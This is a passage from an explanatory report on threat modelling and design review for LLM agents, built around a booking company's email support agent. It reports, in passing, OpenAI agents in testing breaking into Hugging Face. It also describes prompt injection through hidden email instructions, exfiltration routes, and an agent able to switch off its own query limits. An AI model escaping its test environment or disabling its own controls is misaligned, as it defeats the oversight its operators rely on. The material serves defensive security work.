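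FRAME's experts saw the tool's ranking before they rated it, which is much easier than writing their own. A plausible list can persuade people even when it is incomplete. The Shostack + Friends Blog made a similar complaint about a threat model from a recent language model, calling it bad but "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine". The blog's more serious objection was that the information was out of date. It also objected that the threat model began with assets and attackers, but that is partly a matter of taste, since STRIDE-AI begins with assets too.

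None of the four tools was tested against threat models that experts had written independently. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) ran such a test on six other tools. It compared 56 generated threat models for two biometric login systems with four sets of threats from human novices and experts. The generated threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools did poorly overall, especially at finding the threats that experts found. Prompt wording mattered about as much as the model's reasoning ability.

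*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* (Zelenskiy and Sadovykh, 2025) tested three models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. It too found the models' results shallower and less reliable than experts' threat models, but the models also suggested some plausible threats that weren't among the known ones.

*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight language models on one part of threat modelling, sorting threats to 5G networks into STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or well enough to rely on.

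Errors in risk ratings matter more than wrong labels. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated cybersecurity risks an average of 1.66 points lower than human experts did. If the experts were right, a team that relied on a model's ratings would stop adding controls too soon.

Newer models have since replaced all the OpenAI and Anthropic models named in these tests, so we can't infer from these results whether current models still trail experts, or by how much. For now, a team can reasonably use a model to draft or extend a list of threats, and have somebody who knows the system decide what belongs on it.

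### Measuring completeness without a full list

These studies report very different success rates, partly because nobody has a full list of the threats to any real system. An analyst can always describe more threats, and there is no agreed way to count them. For example, the theft of the booking company's customer records could count as one scenario or as twelve complete attacks.

At the design stage, the system is also incomplete. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) points out that under-specified designs have limited earlier attempts to automate the analysis. Some threats depend on choices that nobody has made yet, such as which chat app the agent will use and whether that app loads linked images automatically.

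Researchers therefore have to measure completeness against a substitute, and each substitute favours certain answers. A method scored against a catalogue gets no credit for finding threats its editors didn't know about. Experts disagree, overlook things, and work at different levels of detail. Known vulnerabilities are real, but practice applications contain only those their makers chose to include, which may not cover harmful decisions by an agent. Broad categories such as OWASP's can hide large differences, because a method gets the same credit for finding one kind of prompt injection as for finding ten.

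The same problem affects *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), which compared STRIDE with MAESTRO, a newer method for agents, on a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. The researchers built a catalogue of threats using MAESTRO, ran a STRIDE-based language-model tool five times, and had another model judge which of the catalogue's threats the tool had found. Because the catalogue came from MAESTRO, a low score for STRIDE could mean either that STRIDE missed real threats or that it described the system differently.

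To reduce this bias, the researchers also sorted STRIDE's extra threats into those that were valid and new, those that overlapped with a threat already matched, and those that the system's design didn't support. Other studies could copy this step, because otherwise a valid threat missing from the reference list looks like a mistake or is left out of the results.

A team with no reference list can still get a rough estimate by having two people or groups work separately and comparing their lists. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations:

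estimated total = (threats on the first list × threats on the second list) / threats on both

Suppose one group lists 20 threats, a second group lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's threats, so it probably found about half of all the threats, which would make 30 in total. Together the groups listed 25, which leaves about five that neither found.

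The calculation assumes that the lists are independent and that all threats are equally easy to find. ThreMoLIA's results show that the estimate can be too low when these assumptions fail. On the larger application, one configuration covered 54 vulnerabilities, another covered 52, and the merged results covered 58. If merging simply pooled the two lists, 48 vulnerabilities were on both, and the formula gives a total of 58.5, so the search looks finished. In fact there were 63 vulnerabilities, so the merged results missed five. Both lists came from the same model, which presumably tended to miss the same vulnerabilities each time.

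The estimate is therefore better treated as a minimum, and it is more useful if the two lists come from different sources, such as one from a developer using STRIDE and one from a language model using a current catalogue. Somebody also has to decide when two differently worded threats are the same. If lists of 20 and 15 have only two threats in common, the estimate rises to 150, and the team should first check whether the groups were describing the system at the same level of detail. If they were, most of the threats have yet to be found.

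## How can teams be organised to challenge design decisions?

Designers are badly placed to find mistakes in their own designs because they hold the assumptions behind them and usually want the project to go ahead. Independent challenge is criticism by people who did not make the design and whose objections the designers must answer. The table describes the usual form of five common arrangements, though companies vary and often combine them.

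| Arrangement | Who takes part | When | What they see | Can they block a decision? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitated session | The engineers and a security specialist | Early on, and after big changes | The diagram, and whatever the engineers think to mention | No | The engineers defend what they have already decided |
| Trained team member | An engineer with extra security training | Every week | Nearly everything the team does | Rarely | Deadlines win, because the member reports to the manager who set them |
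| Central design review | Senior architects and security staff | Before building or launch | A written design | Usually | A queue forms, so teams come late or avoid the review |
| Red team on paper | People playing the attacker | Once a design exists | The design, sometimes with parts held back | No | Nobody has to act on the report |
| Outside reviewers | Consultants, auditors or researchers | At milestones, or after an incident | What the company shows them | Only if a contract, a regulator or an earlier promise gives them the power | They run out of time before they understand the system |

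Central review is the hardest arrangement to sustain, although its power to block designs makes it look the strongest. If a company has 30 teams and each makes one significant design change every two weeks, there are 15 changes to review each week. A board that meets for two hours a week can give each change eight minutes, which is barely enough time to read the diagram. The board therefore has to choose which designs it reviews, and teams soon learn to describe their changes so that they fall below the threshold for review.

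A trained team member can review changes without a queue and hears about them while they are still easy to drop. This person can sensibly handle routine changes and send the few serious ones to the board. The criteria for "serious" should be easy to check, such as whether a change adds permission to write data, make payments or send messages, because a team under pressure will interpret a vague rule in its own favour.

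A paper red team is good at finding routes the designers never considered, as happened in the drone wargame. Its members are playing attackers, though, so someone else has to look for accidents.

### Which skills does a review need?

The NCSC wants design work to draw on both machine-learning expertise and knowledge of the wider system. It cites research that found many machine-learning practitioners were unaware of the weaknesses of their algorithms or lacked the tools to assess them. Data science courses also don't always cover security.

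At the booking company, a machine-learning engineer would know how often the model misreads an email, and a database engineer would know which changes the database can undo. Someone from customer support might know that customers often write from an address other than the one they booked with. This is the least technical of the three facts, but it means that any control that identifies customers by their address would often fail.

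Many software teams work in sprints, which are short cycles of a few weeks. The NCSC suggests that these teams consider a security review in each sprint. The review can be brief if the team only asks which permissions and which arrows on the diagram are new since last time, but it can then miss risks that build up across sprints. For example, an agent might get access to a calendar in one sprint, a shared drive in the next and outgoing email in the third. Each change looks harmless, but together they allow a stranger's instructions to reach the agent and the agent to send out the company's files. The team therefore also needs to review the whole diagram from time to time.

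*SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed division of labour. It adds security duties to each role in MLOps (machine learning operations), the work of deploying and maintaining models.

| Role | Security work | Main stage |
|---|---|---|
| Business stakeholder | Sets security goals, requirements and policies, often with outside experts | Planning |
| Solution architect | Designs the system, chooses its technology and helps to model threats | Design |
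| Data scientist | Trains the model to resist attacks and protect privacy | Development |
| Data engineer | Protects data on its way into the system | Development |
| Software engineer | Writes secure code | Development |
| DevOps engineer | Builds security into automated releases and monitoring | Development and deployment |
| MLOps engineer | Coordinates the previous four roles and looks after the running models | Development and deployment |
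| SecMLOps engineer | Assesses and tests security, and leads the response to incidents | Mostly deployment |

The list helps find work that nobody is doing. A small company can give several roles to one person. It should follow the role descriptions in the paper's text rather than the summary table, which seems to swap the knowledge that the data scientist and the data engineer need.

However, none of the eight roles includes opposing a design. The architect makes the main design choices and also helps look for threats to them, with outside experts if the company can afford them. The SecMLOps engineer would be a natural challenger, but most of the work Zhang and colleagues describe for this role comes after the design stage. A company that adopts the scheme should bring this person in earlier, or name a challenger for each major decision. Zhang and colleagues' test of security measures on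 a pedestrian detection system doesn't show whether splitting the work among eight roles helps.

### What makes a challenge effective?

Bank supervisors in the United States faced this problem before most AI companies did, because banks use statistical models to approve loans and measure risk. In 2011 the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, made "effective challenge" a guiding principle. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and bring about appropriate changes. It depends on three things:

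- Incentives. People challenge a model more readily if they are separate from its developers, and if pay and company culture support them.
- Competence. They need the technical knowledge to analyse the model.
- Influence. They need explicit authority, stature within the organisation and support from senior managers, or nobody will act on what they find.

A challenge can fail if any one of these is missing, and most of the arrangements above are weak in at least one. The trained team member is usually competent but depends on the project's manager. A paper red team has a strong incentive to find problems but little influence over what happens next.

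OpenAI may have had a failure of influence before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In October 2026, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to the company, citing a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is right, the employees knew of the problem and spoke up, but could not change the decision.

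The 2011 guidance also explains why a company can't rely on a model's users to challenge it. Users may not bother if the model hardly affects their results or if change looks expensive. They concentrate on the parts that affect their own performance and rarely question a result that benefits them. Support staff at the booking company would complain sooner about an agent that gave them extra work than about one that closed customers' requests too early, especially if their manager counted closed requests.

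In April 2026 the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the 2011 guidance, and the agencies issued a replacement. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but now says it requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The definition no longer includes pay or culture, though the guidance still warns about conflicting incentives between developers and validators. It also says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk management.

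The replacement sets no enforceable standards, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI. It would therefore not cover a bank's email agent, although the agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for such systems. The agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. A separate OCC (2026) framework for bank examiners covers what the OCC calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, and has a section on internal audit and independent challenge. An AI team can use the three conditions as good advice, but it shouldn't present the 2011 guidance as a current rule.

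### A design review, from proposal to sign-off

Suppose the booking company has grown from one developer to about twenty people. The engineer who owns the support agent wants to give it write access to the bookings database so it can cancel or move a booking when a customer asks by email.

The owner first writes the decision down on a page or two. Staff handle 200 emailed requests to change bookings each week, at about three minutes each, which takes ten hours. The proposal to have an agent make these changes rests on three assumptions: the sender's address shows who the customer is, the database can undo any mistake, and the agent will pick the wrong booking less than once in 100 requests. The owner also records the rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them, because those reasons can stop being true. Staff could keep making the changes by hand, but that would still take ten hours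 a week. Customers could make their own changes on the website, but many would still send emails.

The company then picks a challenger, a database engineer who did not work on the agent and gains nothing from its launch. The challenger looks for ways this decision could lead to customers losing their bookings or the company losing money, whether by attack or by mistake. The challenger has one working day and receives the written decision, the data flow diagram, the attack trees, the proposed account's permissions and some of the agent's past replies. For each objection, the challenger must describe a sequence of events and the evidence that would settle it. "The agent might be unsafe" doesn't qualify, because the owner can't answer it.

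The challenger sends the objections in writing before anyone meets, so that the owner can't talk them away before they are on record.

| Objection | Owner's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can forge a sender's address, and many customers write from a different address anyway | The system will email a confirmation link to the address on the booking before it changes anything | Design changed |
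| The account can write to the whole bookings table, so a query with a missing condition could cancel thousands of bookings | The agent will only be able to call a small program in the database, which changes one booking at a time and at most 20 an hour | Design changed |
| The old production password is still in a workspace file, so the agent could go around that program | The owner has deleted the file and changed the password | The challenger tried the old password, and it failed |
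| The database can undo a cancellation, but the payment program sends the refund within minutes | Mistakes will be rare, and customers hate waiting for refunds | Not agreed |

After the second answer, the agent no longer has write access in the original sense. Good reviews often have this result. The owner wanted customers to get quick changes, and write access to the table was only the most obvious way to provide them.

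The company gives the owner and challenger two working days to agree before a dispute is escalated. The refund dispute goes to the head of operations, who is responsible for the losses if refunds go wrong. The agent keeps its read-only account until the dispute is settled. Otherwise, an owner could win by launching while the argument continues.

The challenger wants to hold every refund for a day. The owner estimates that one change in 100, or two a week, will be wrong despite the confirmation links, because people click on links without reading. The head of operations decides to hold refunds above $200 for a day and release the rest at once. Two wrong refunds a week would then cost the company at most $400. If something went badly wrong, the limit of 20 changes an hour would cap the loss from immediate refunds at $4,000 an hour until somebody noticed.

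The head of operations signs for this residual risk in a record that includes both figures, the date and a name. The challenger doesn't have to agree, and the record includes the objection in the challenger's own words. If wrongful refunds later become a problem, the company can check the record to see what it knew at the time.

Finally, the record lists the changes that would reopen the decision:

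- the provider replaces the language model
- the agent gets a new tool, or someone wants it to change invoices too
- the payment program starts to handle refunds differently
- more than 2% of changes are wrong in any month
- six months pass

The 2026 bank guidance similarly recommends fresh analysis and a review of existing controls when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. The company should set these triggers before launch because of escalation of commitment, which Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey describe in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* as a tendency to persist with losing courses of action, or even intensify them. An owner who has spent months on the agent will find it easy to explain away an error rate of 3%, but harder if a 2% trigger is already on record.

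Sometimes a team can't wait for a review before launching a system. The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before validating it. In that case, it recommends telling the people affected about the model's limitations, and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The booking company could start with ten changes a day and have a person check each one. The Federal Reserve also suggests tracking recommendations, responses and exceptions in documentation. Exceptions are probably the most useful of these to count, because a company that launches most of its systems before reviewing them doesn't really have a review process.

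All this takes perhaps two days of people's time, so the company should reserve it for decisions that could do serious harm or would be hard to reverse.

### Does organised dissent improve decisions?

The review above gives someone the job of objecting. Psychologists have mostly found that this works less well than having someone who really disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed a compensation case with what seemed to be three other people, whose arguments the experimenters had programmed. Two of them agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for a high amount. Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, while others learned that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The dissenter used identical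 arguments in both cases. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted the thoughts and noted which were the participants' own.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison of the two, the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. The devil's advocate and the authentic dissenter used the same words, so the difference in their effects must have come from what people believed about the speaker.

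Their own experiment measured the quantity and quality of the solutions that people produced. It also varied what the group knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion, which could match the assigned role, contradict it or remain unknown. Sincere dissenters did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate. So if a team member already thinks the design is a mistake, the chair could weaken the effect of that dissent by thanking them for playing devil's advocate.

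Charlan Nemeth, who led this research, explains the finding in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* by saying that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. She also says that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, so a single real dissenter, even a mistaken one, frees the others to think. Another experiment, in which 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates, fits this view. Groups that began divided found the best candidate more often than groups that began united behind a worse one, even when nobody had initially preferred the best candidate.

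Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested whether disagreement stops groups from seeking information that supports what they already prefer. They studied 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, so their results may carry over to engineers at work better than results from students in a laboratory would. The participants worked in groups of three. In some groups everyone preferred the same option at the start, while in others one member disagreed. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement prevented the bias more effectively than a devil's advocate did.

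A team can appoint a devil's advocate, who only criticises the plan, or use dialectical inquiry, in which someone starts from opposite assumptions and builds a rival plan, and the group debates the two. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared these methods in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, using 25 groups that worked on a complex planning task. The groups with devil's advocates took longer to produce a plan but came up with better assumptions. This is encouraging for design reviews, which depend heavily on finding bad assumptions, and it makes Varol's (2018) claim that using a devil's advocate "doesn't work" seem too strong. But the sample was small, and because every group used one of the two methods, the study can't show whether either is better than ordinary discussion.

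A third technique, the premortem, gives everyone the job of finding faults. The team imagines that the project has already failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the technique. At the booking company, the team might imagine that it is next December and the agent has cancelled 3,000 bookings. Nobody has to pretend to disagree with colleagues, and people write before they hear what the most senior person thinks. In a 2010 experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence is only an improvement if people were overconfident, and the experiment didn't test whether they went on to make better decisions.

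This research is most useful to a design review for choosing the challenger. The chair can ask several people for written opinions before any discussion, then appoint someone who actually opposes the proposal. If everyone is in favour, a premortem is a low-effort second choice, and an appointed critic with a precise brief is still likely to be worth having. The database engineer's objection about the old password could be tested, and it was valid whatever the engineer privately thought of the agent. The experiments mostly dealt with matters of judgement, where sincerity probably matters more.

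### The dismissals at OpenAI

Sincere dissenters also need to be able to keep their jobs. In early October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

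OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for a breach of trust. In the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), the company said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons or link the firings to the researchers' contact with METR.

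According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI believed that model designs had leaked to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. The dismissals came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had some reason to worry about its secrets. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group.

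The researchers deny wrongdoing and say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required, while the company was still working out its policies for the investigation. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says the reason she heard was her access to an executive's email. She says she had this access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and told the executive within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message.

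People outside the company can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not given its specific grounds and most of the detail on the other side comes from the researchers themselves. Either way, OpenAI has a legitimate interest in secrecy. The NCSC warns that publishing too much about a model's architecture or training data can help attackers, and advises organisations to weigh the benefits of sharing against that risk. Letting reviewers talk to outsiders creates a new data flow out of the company, which could expose such details.

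The researchers' most persuasive point is that if conduct "considered normal last month" can now lead to dismissal, other employees have to guess what is allowed. This point doesn't depend on who is right. In the terms of the 2011 bank guidance, such uncertainty damages incentives, because a cautious employee's safest choice is to avoid both outside reviewers and awkward findings. In their letter, the researchers ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

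A company that wants real challenge to its design decisions could set rules for sharing material before it has a dispute. The rules should say which material a reviewer may share, who can approve exceptions, and which channel to use. Someone outside the reviewer's own management should investigate alleged breaches. The channel should keep a record. Disappearing messages protect confidential conversations if a phone is stolen, but they leave an honest reviewer with no way to prove what was in them.

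### Do outsiders know enough about the system?

The researchers also want OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors in the company. Outsiders' careers don't depend on the product's launch, and they don't share all of the staff's assumptions. Someone who had never seen OpenAI's tests might well have asked why agents in separate runs could not reach each other.

The usual objection to outside reviewers is that they don't understand what they are reviewing. They see the documents the company gives them, which describe the system as its designers believe it to be. They raise problems that the team solved long ago, and the team loses time explaining. They can also miss the faults that matter most. In the booking company's review, a competent outsider would probably have spotted the forged addresses, because that problem affects nearly every system that trusts email, but only someone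 familiar with the payment program would have known that refunds go out within minutes.

This argument is stronger against relying on outsiders alone than against using them at all. Much of the difficulty comes from their limited time and access. Suppose it takes three days to learn a system. An outsider who comes for five days has two left for criticism, so four visits by four different people provide eight days of criticism out of 20. If the same person makes all four visits and the system hasn't changed much, they provide 17. METR's six days at OpenAI were only one day longer than one such visit. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly committed in September 2026 to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

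Longer access can make auditors less independent. People who spend a year with a team begin to share its assumptions and make friends on it, and an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to soften criticism. The company can reduce these risks by changing the auditor every year or two and by letting the auditor publish findings without the approval of the team under review. It should also decide in advance which questions the auditor may not ask, and list them in the published report so that readers can tell which parts of the system passed and which nobody examined.

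It often works best for an outsider to choose the questions and for an insider who doesn't own the design to find the answers and show the evidence. The outsider can ask whether each action can be undone, and who has tried to undo it, without knowing about the payment program.

A solo developer, like the one who started the booking company, has no colleagues to challenge a design. Two small companies that do not compete could review each other's riskiest decision once a quarter. Each would spend about a day on this and get a challenger who has nothing to gain from the launch.

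## How can assessment criteria be derived from a reference architecture?

In the booking company's design review, the database engineer tried the old production password and it failed, which settled the objection that day. If somebody puts a working password back into the workspace next month, the company will probably find out only if a written criterion requires someone to check.

A company could write criteria from its threat model alone, but it would then check only for problems that its own people had thought of. A reference architecture adds controls that the designers of many similar systems have found necessary. It is too general to use by itself, though, so the following procedure combines the two:

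1. Choose a reference architecture that fits the system.
2. List the system's parts, data flows and trust boundaries, and match them to the architecture.
3. Attach the threats from the threat model to each of them.
4. For each threat, state a control objective, which is what must be true for the threat to be countered.
5. Write a criterion for each objective, with the evidence to look at, the test to run and the rule for passing.
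6. Record where the system departs from the architecture, and why.
7. Trace every criterion back to a threat, and every threat forward to a criterion.

### Which architecture fits an email agent?

To meet the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025), Australian government agencies must take the first step, which is to evaluate existing reference architectures. The standard consists of numbered statements, each with at least one required or recommended criterion. Evaluating existing architectures is a required criterion, while monitoring new ones, including those for large language models, is a recommended one. In its launch announcement, however, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) only "encouraged" agencies to begin applying the standard.

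The notes under the required criterion mention reusing trained models, choosing between building and buying, avoiding dependence on one vendor, and consistency across government. They don't mention security, which the standard covers elsewhere. An agency could therefore satisfy this criterion with an architecture that does little to counter the threats it faces. A better check for the booking company is whether an architecture puts controls where the attack trees show they are needed.

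NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* does this well, although it predates agents like OpenClaw. Older company networks had a strong outer defence and largely trusted anyone who got past it. NIST instead tells designers to assume an attacker is already inside the network. For the support agent, the equivalent assumption is that a stranger's instructions are already in the prompt.

In a zero trust design, a policy decision point decides whether to allow each request, and a policy enforcement point lets the request through or stops it. NIST compares this to an airport, where everyone who passes the security checkpoint can walk around the boarding area, which is an "implicit trust zone". The checkpoint can't control what happens inside that zone, so designers should keep the zone small by putting each checkpoint as close as possible to whatever it protects.

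With OpenClaw's default settings, nearly the whole workstation is an implicit trust zone. Once the model has received an email, the shell, browser and message tool carry out the model's instructions. Zero trust would put a checkpoint in front of each tool and the database. NIST also says that access to one resource should not automatically give access to another. This scheme can include the agent, because NIST's "subjects" include applications and other non-human entities that request access.

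The company then searches its diagram for flows without a checkpoint. OWASP SAMM's *Architecture Assessment*, part of a model that organisations use to rate and improve their software security, describes a systematic way to do this. The reviewer checks each interface against every security requirement. If the agent has six interfaces (email, Telegram, the web, files, the database and the model provider) and the company has ten requirements, that makes 60 checks. Many will take seconds, and the reviewer is less likely to miss an interface such as Telegram.

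### From a threat to a requirement

The middle steps of the procedure resemble those of Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Its protection profiles set requirements for a type of product, such as a security chip, while a "security target" covers one particular product. Both normally follow the same chain, which Common Criteria's *General model* (2022) sets out:

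- The security problem consists of threats, the organisation's security policies, and assumptions about the environment in which the product will run.
- Security objectives describe the solution in ordinary language. Some apply to the product and others to its environment.
- Functional requirements restate the product's objectives in a standardised language, in more detail, so that evaluators know exactly what to check.

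In one of the standard's examples, the threat is that someone reads confidential information on its way from A to B. The objective is for the product to keep everything sent between A and B confidential. A requirement might then specify the encryption.

Each link in the chain needs a written rationale with two parts. The tracing shows that every objective addresses at least one part of the security problem and that no part lacks an objective. The justification is an argument that achieving the objectives would counter the threat.

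A team in a hurry will be tempted to skip the justification, because drawing an arrow is much easier than explaining it. For example, the booking company could draw an arrow from "customer records stolen" to "the shell runs in a sandbox". If someone then had to explain why the sandbox stops theft, they would soon remember that the email tool and the image links both work outside it.

In a Common Criteria evaluation, evaluators take the list of threats as given and don't check whether it is complete. According to a note in the standard, the usefulness of the results depends strongly on the quality of this list. Evaluators also treat the assumptions about the environment as true without testing them, although they can reject unrealistic ones.

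This treatment of assumptions would be dangerous for an AI agent. If evaluators can't get evidence about a third-party component, the standard treats it as part of the environment and adds an objective that it works as intended. A language model from an outside provider is often such a component. If the booking company assumed that its model worked as intended, it would be assuming that prompt injection never succeeds. It should instead write criteria that a well-designed system would pass even if the model followed every instruction in every email.

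Dividing the objectives is still useful because it shows who has to do what. Eurosmart's *PP0084 CC2022 Update v0.3 Public Review Draft* (2025), a draft protection profile for security chips, has separate objectives for the chip, the software embedded in it and the operational environment. The booking company could also set separate objectives for the model provider, its own software and the people who run the workstation.

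### One criterion nobody can test, and one they can

Suppose a manager proposes the criterion "the agent is protected against prompt injection", and an engineer proposes "outbound messages go only to addresses on a list the agent cannot edit". The engineer's criterion relies on a relay, a program that every email and chat message has to pass through.

| | "Protected against prompt injection" | "Only to addresses on a list the agent cannot edit" |
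|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A description of the filter, and results from some test attacks | The relay's settings and log, and the permissions on the list |
| Test | Send the agent emails with hidden instructions | Send something to an unlisted address by every route out, then try to add the address to the list |
| Rule for passing | Unclear, since an attack with new wording might still work | Nothing gets out, and the list stays the same |

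More testing doesn't fix the problem with the manager's version. If an assessor sends 500 attack emails and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.6% per email, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who sends 500 emails has a 95% chance of at least one success. The 0.6% limit also assumes that real attackers write the same kinds of emails as the assessor.

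The company could make the criterion testable by requiring that fewer than 1% of a named set of attacks succeed. The results would help the company compare models, but would only show how the agent handles those attacks.

The engineer's version is easier to test because there are only five routes out, all controlled by ordinary software: email, Telegram messages, image links in Telegram, the shell and the browser. An assessor can try them all in an afternoon. The result depends on the data flow diagram being complete, so someone has to repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new tool or channel.

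Official guidance contains both kinds of wording. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, which extends the Australian standard to agents, tells agencies to give each agent a unique identity, which an assessor can check. It also tells them to give agents "the right level of authorisation", which nobody can check until the agency specifies that level. Its notes on evaluation include "ensuring the environment does not negatively influence AI agent behaviour", which is about as hard to test as the manager's criterion. Under the main standard, such notes are guidance and not a checklist, so agencies have to turn them into more exact criteria.

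### Five criteria for the support agent

The five criteria below cover the agent after the design review, when it can cancel or move bookings through a small program in the database.

| Criterion | Evidence | Test | Rule for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outbound messages go only to addresses on a list the agent cannot edit | The relay's settings and log; permissions on the list | Try every route to an unlisted address, then try to edit the list | Nothing gets out, and the list stays the same |
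| 2. While answering a customer, the agent can read only that customer's records | Database rules; the code that tells the database which customer it is | In a session for test customer A, ask for B's bookings, then for all bookings, then try to switch to B | None of B's data appears |
| 3. The agent can change a booking only through the booking program, after the customer confirms, one at a time and at most 20 times an hour | The program's code; the account's permissions | Write to the table directly; call the program without a confirmation, with two bookings at once, and for a 21st time in an hour | The database refuses all four |
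| 4. No query from the agent runs for more than five seconds | Time limits, and who can change them | On a copy of the system, pair every booking with every other, then remove the limit and try again | Both queries stop in time, and the website keeps working |
| 5. For every booking change, the log shows the email, the confirmation and the command behind it, and the agent cannot alter the log | The log and its permissions | Trace 50 changes chosen at random, then try to delete an entry | The assessor can trace all 50, and the deletion fails |

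The assessor should log in with the agent's own account and run these tests directly, rather than asking the agent to run them. If the assessor asks the agent to email a stranger and it declines, the test shows only that the model refused once. The relay might have let the message through if the agent had sent it.

Writing the tests also reveals weaknesses in the controls. If the list for criterion 1 contained every customer, a dishonest customer could write in about someone else's booking and include a hidden instruction to send him the details. This would meet criterion 1, because his address would be on the list, and criterion 2, because the session would be for the other person's records. The list should therefore contain only staff and, for each conversation, the address on the booking under discussion. The relay has to look up that address itself instead of taking it from the agent.

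Criterion 1 depends on criterion 3, because if the booking program could change the email address on a booking, the agent could use the program to edit the list indirectly. Common Criteria records such dependencies, so an author who includes one requirement generally has to include the others it relies on. The booking company's tests for criterion 1 should include an attempt to change an address through the program.

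Criterion 4 has a similar problem. Van hamme and colleagues recommend a time limit set in PostgreSQL, the database in their example. But a PostgreSQL user can normally change that limit for its own session, so an agent that can write its own queries could switch the limit off before running a long one. To pass the second half of the test, the company needs something outside the agent's control that ends long queries.

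None of the criteria names a product. Common Criteria has the same rule for protection profiles, whose functional requirements must not depend on a specific technical solution. An architecture can be implemented in many ways. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* describes 19 example implementations that NIST and 24 collaborators built from commercially available technology. If only one of the 19 could meet a criterion, the criterion would probably describe a product instead of the architecture.

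### A departure the company can defend

Real systems rarely match a reference architecture exactly. NIST admits that an organisation may not be able to implement all the zero trust principles in their purest form. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* provides standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, along with guidance on tailoring them.

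The booking company departs from zero trust in one important way. The architecture calls for strict authentication before anyone gets access to a resource, but customers who send an email don't log in. The company records the departure like this:

| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| The architecture | Authenticate every requester before giving access |
| The system | The agent answers emails about bookings without a login |
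| Reason | Many customers will write by email whatever the website offers, and the company can't make them use its staff login system |
| Substitute | Answers go only to the address on the booking, and changes need a click on a link sent there |
| Remaining risk | Someone who has taken over a customer's mailbox can see and change that customer's bookings |
| Accepted by | The head of operations, for six months or until the agent can change invoices |

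NIST supports the reason, stating that the principles don't apply to anonymous public or consumer-facing processes and that an organisation can't impose its internal policies on customers. It adds that some policies may be possible for registered customers. The company should therefore reconsider if most of its customers eventually have accounts.

The substitute matters more than the reason because it protects the customers. The assessor can test it under criteria 1 and 3. An assessor should treat "the sandbox is off because that is the default" as a defect, because it gives no reason for the choice and offers no substitute.

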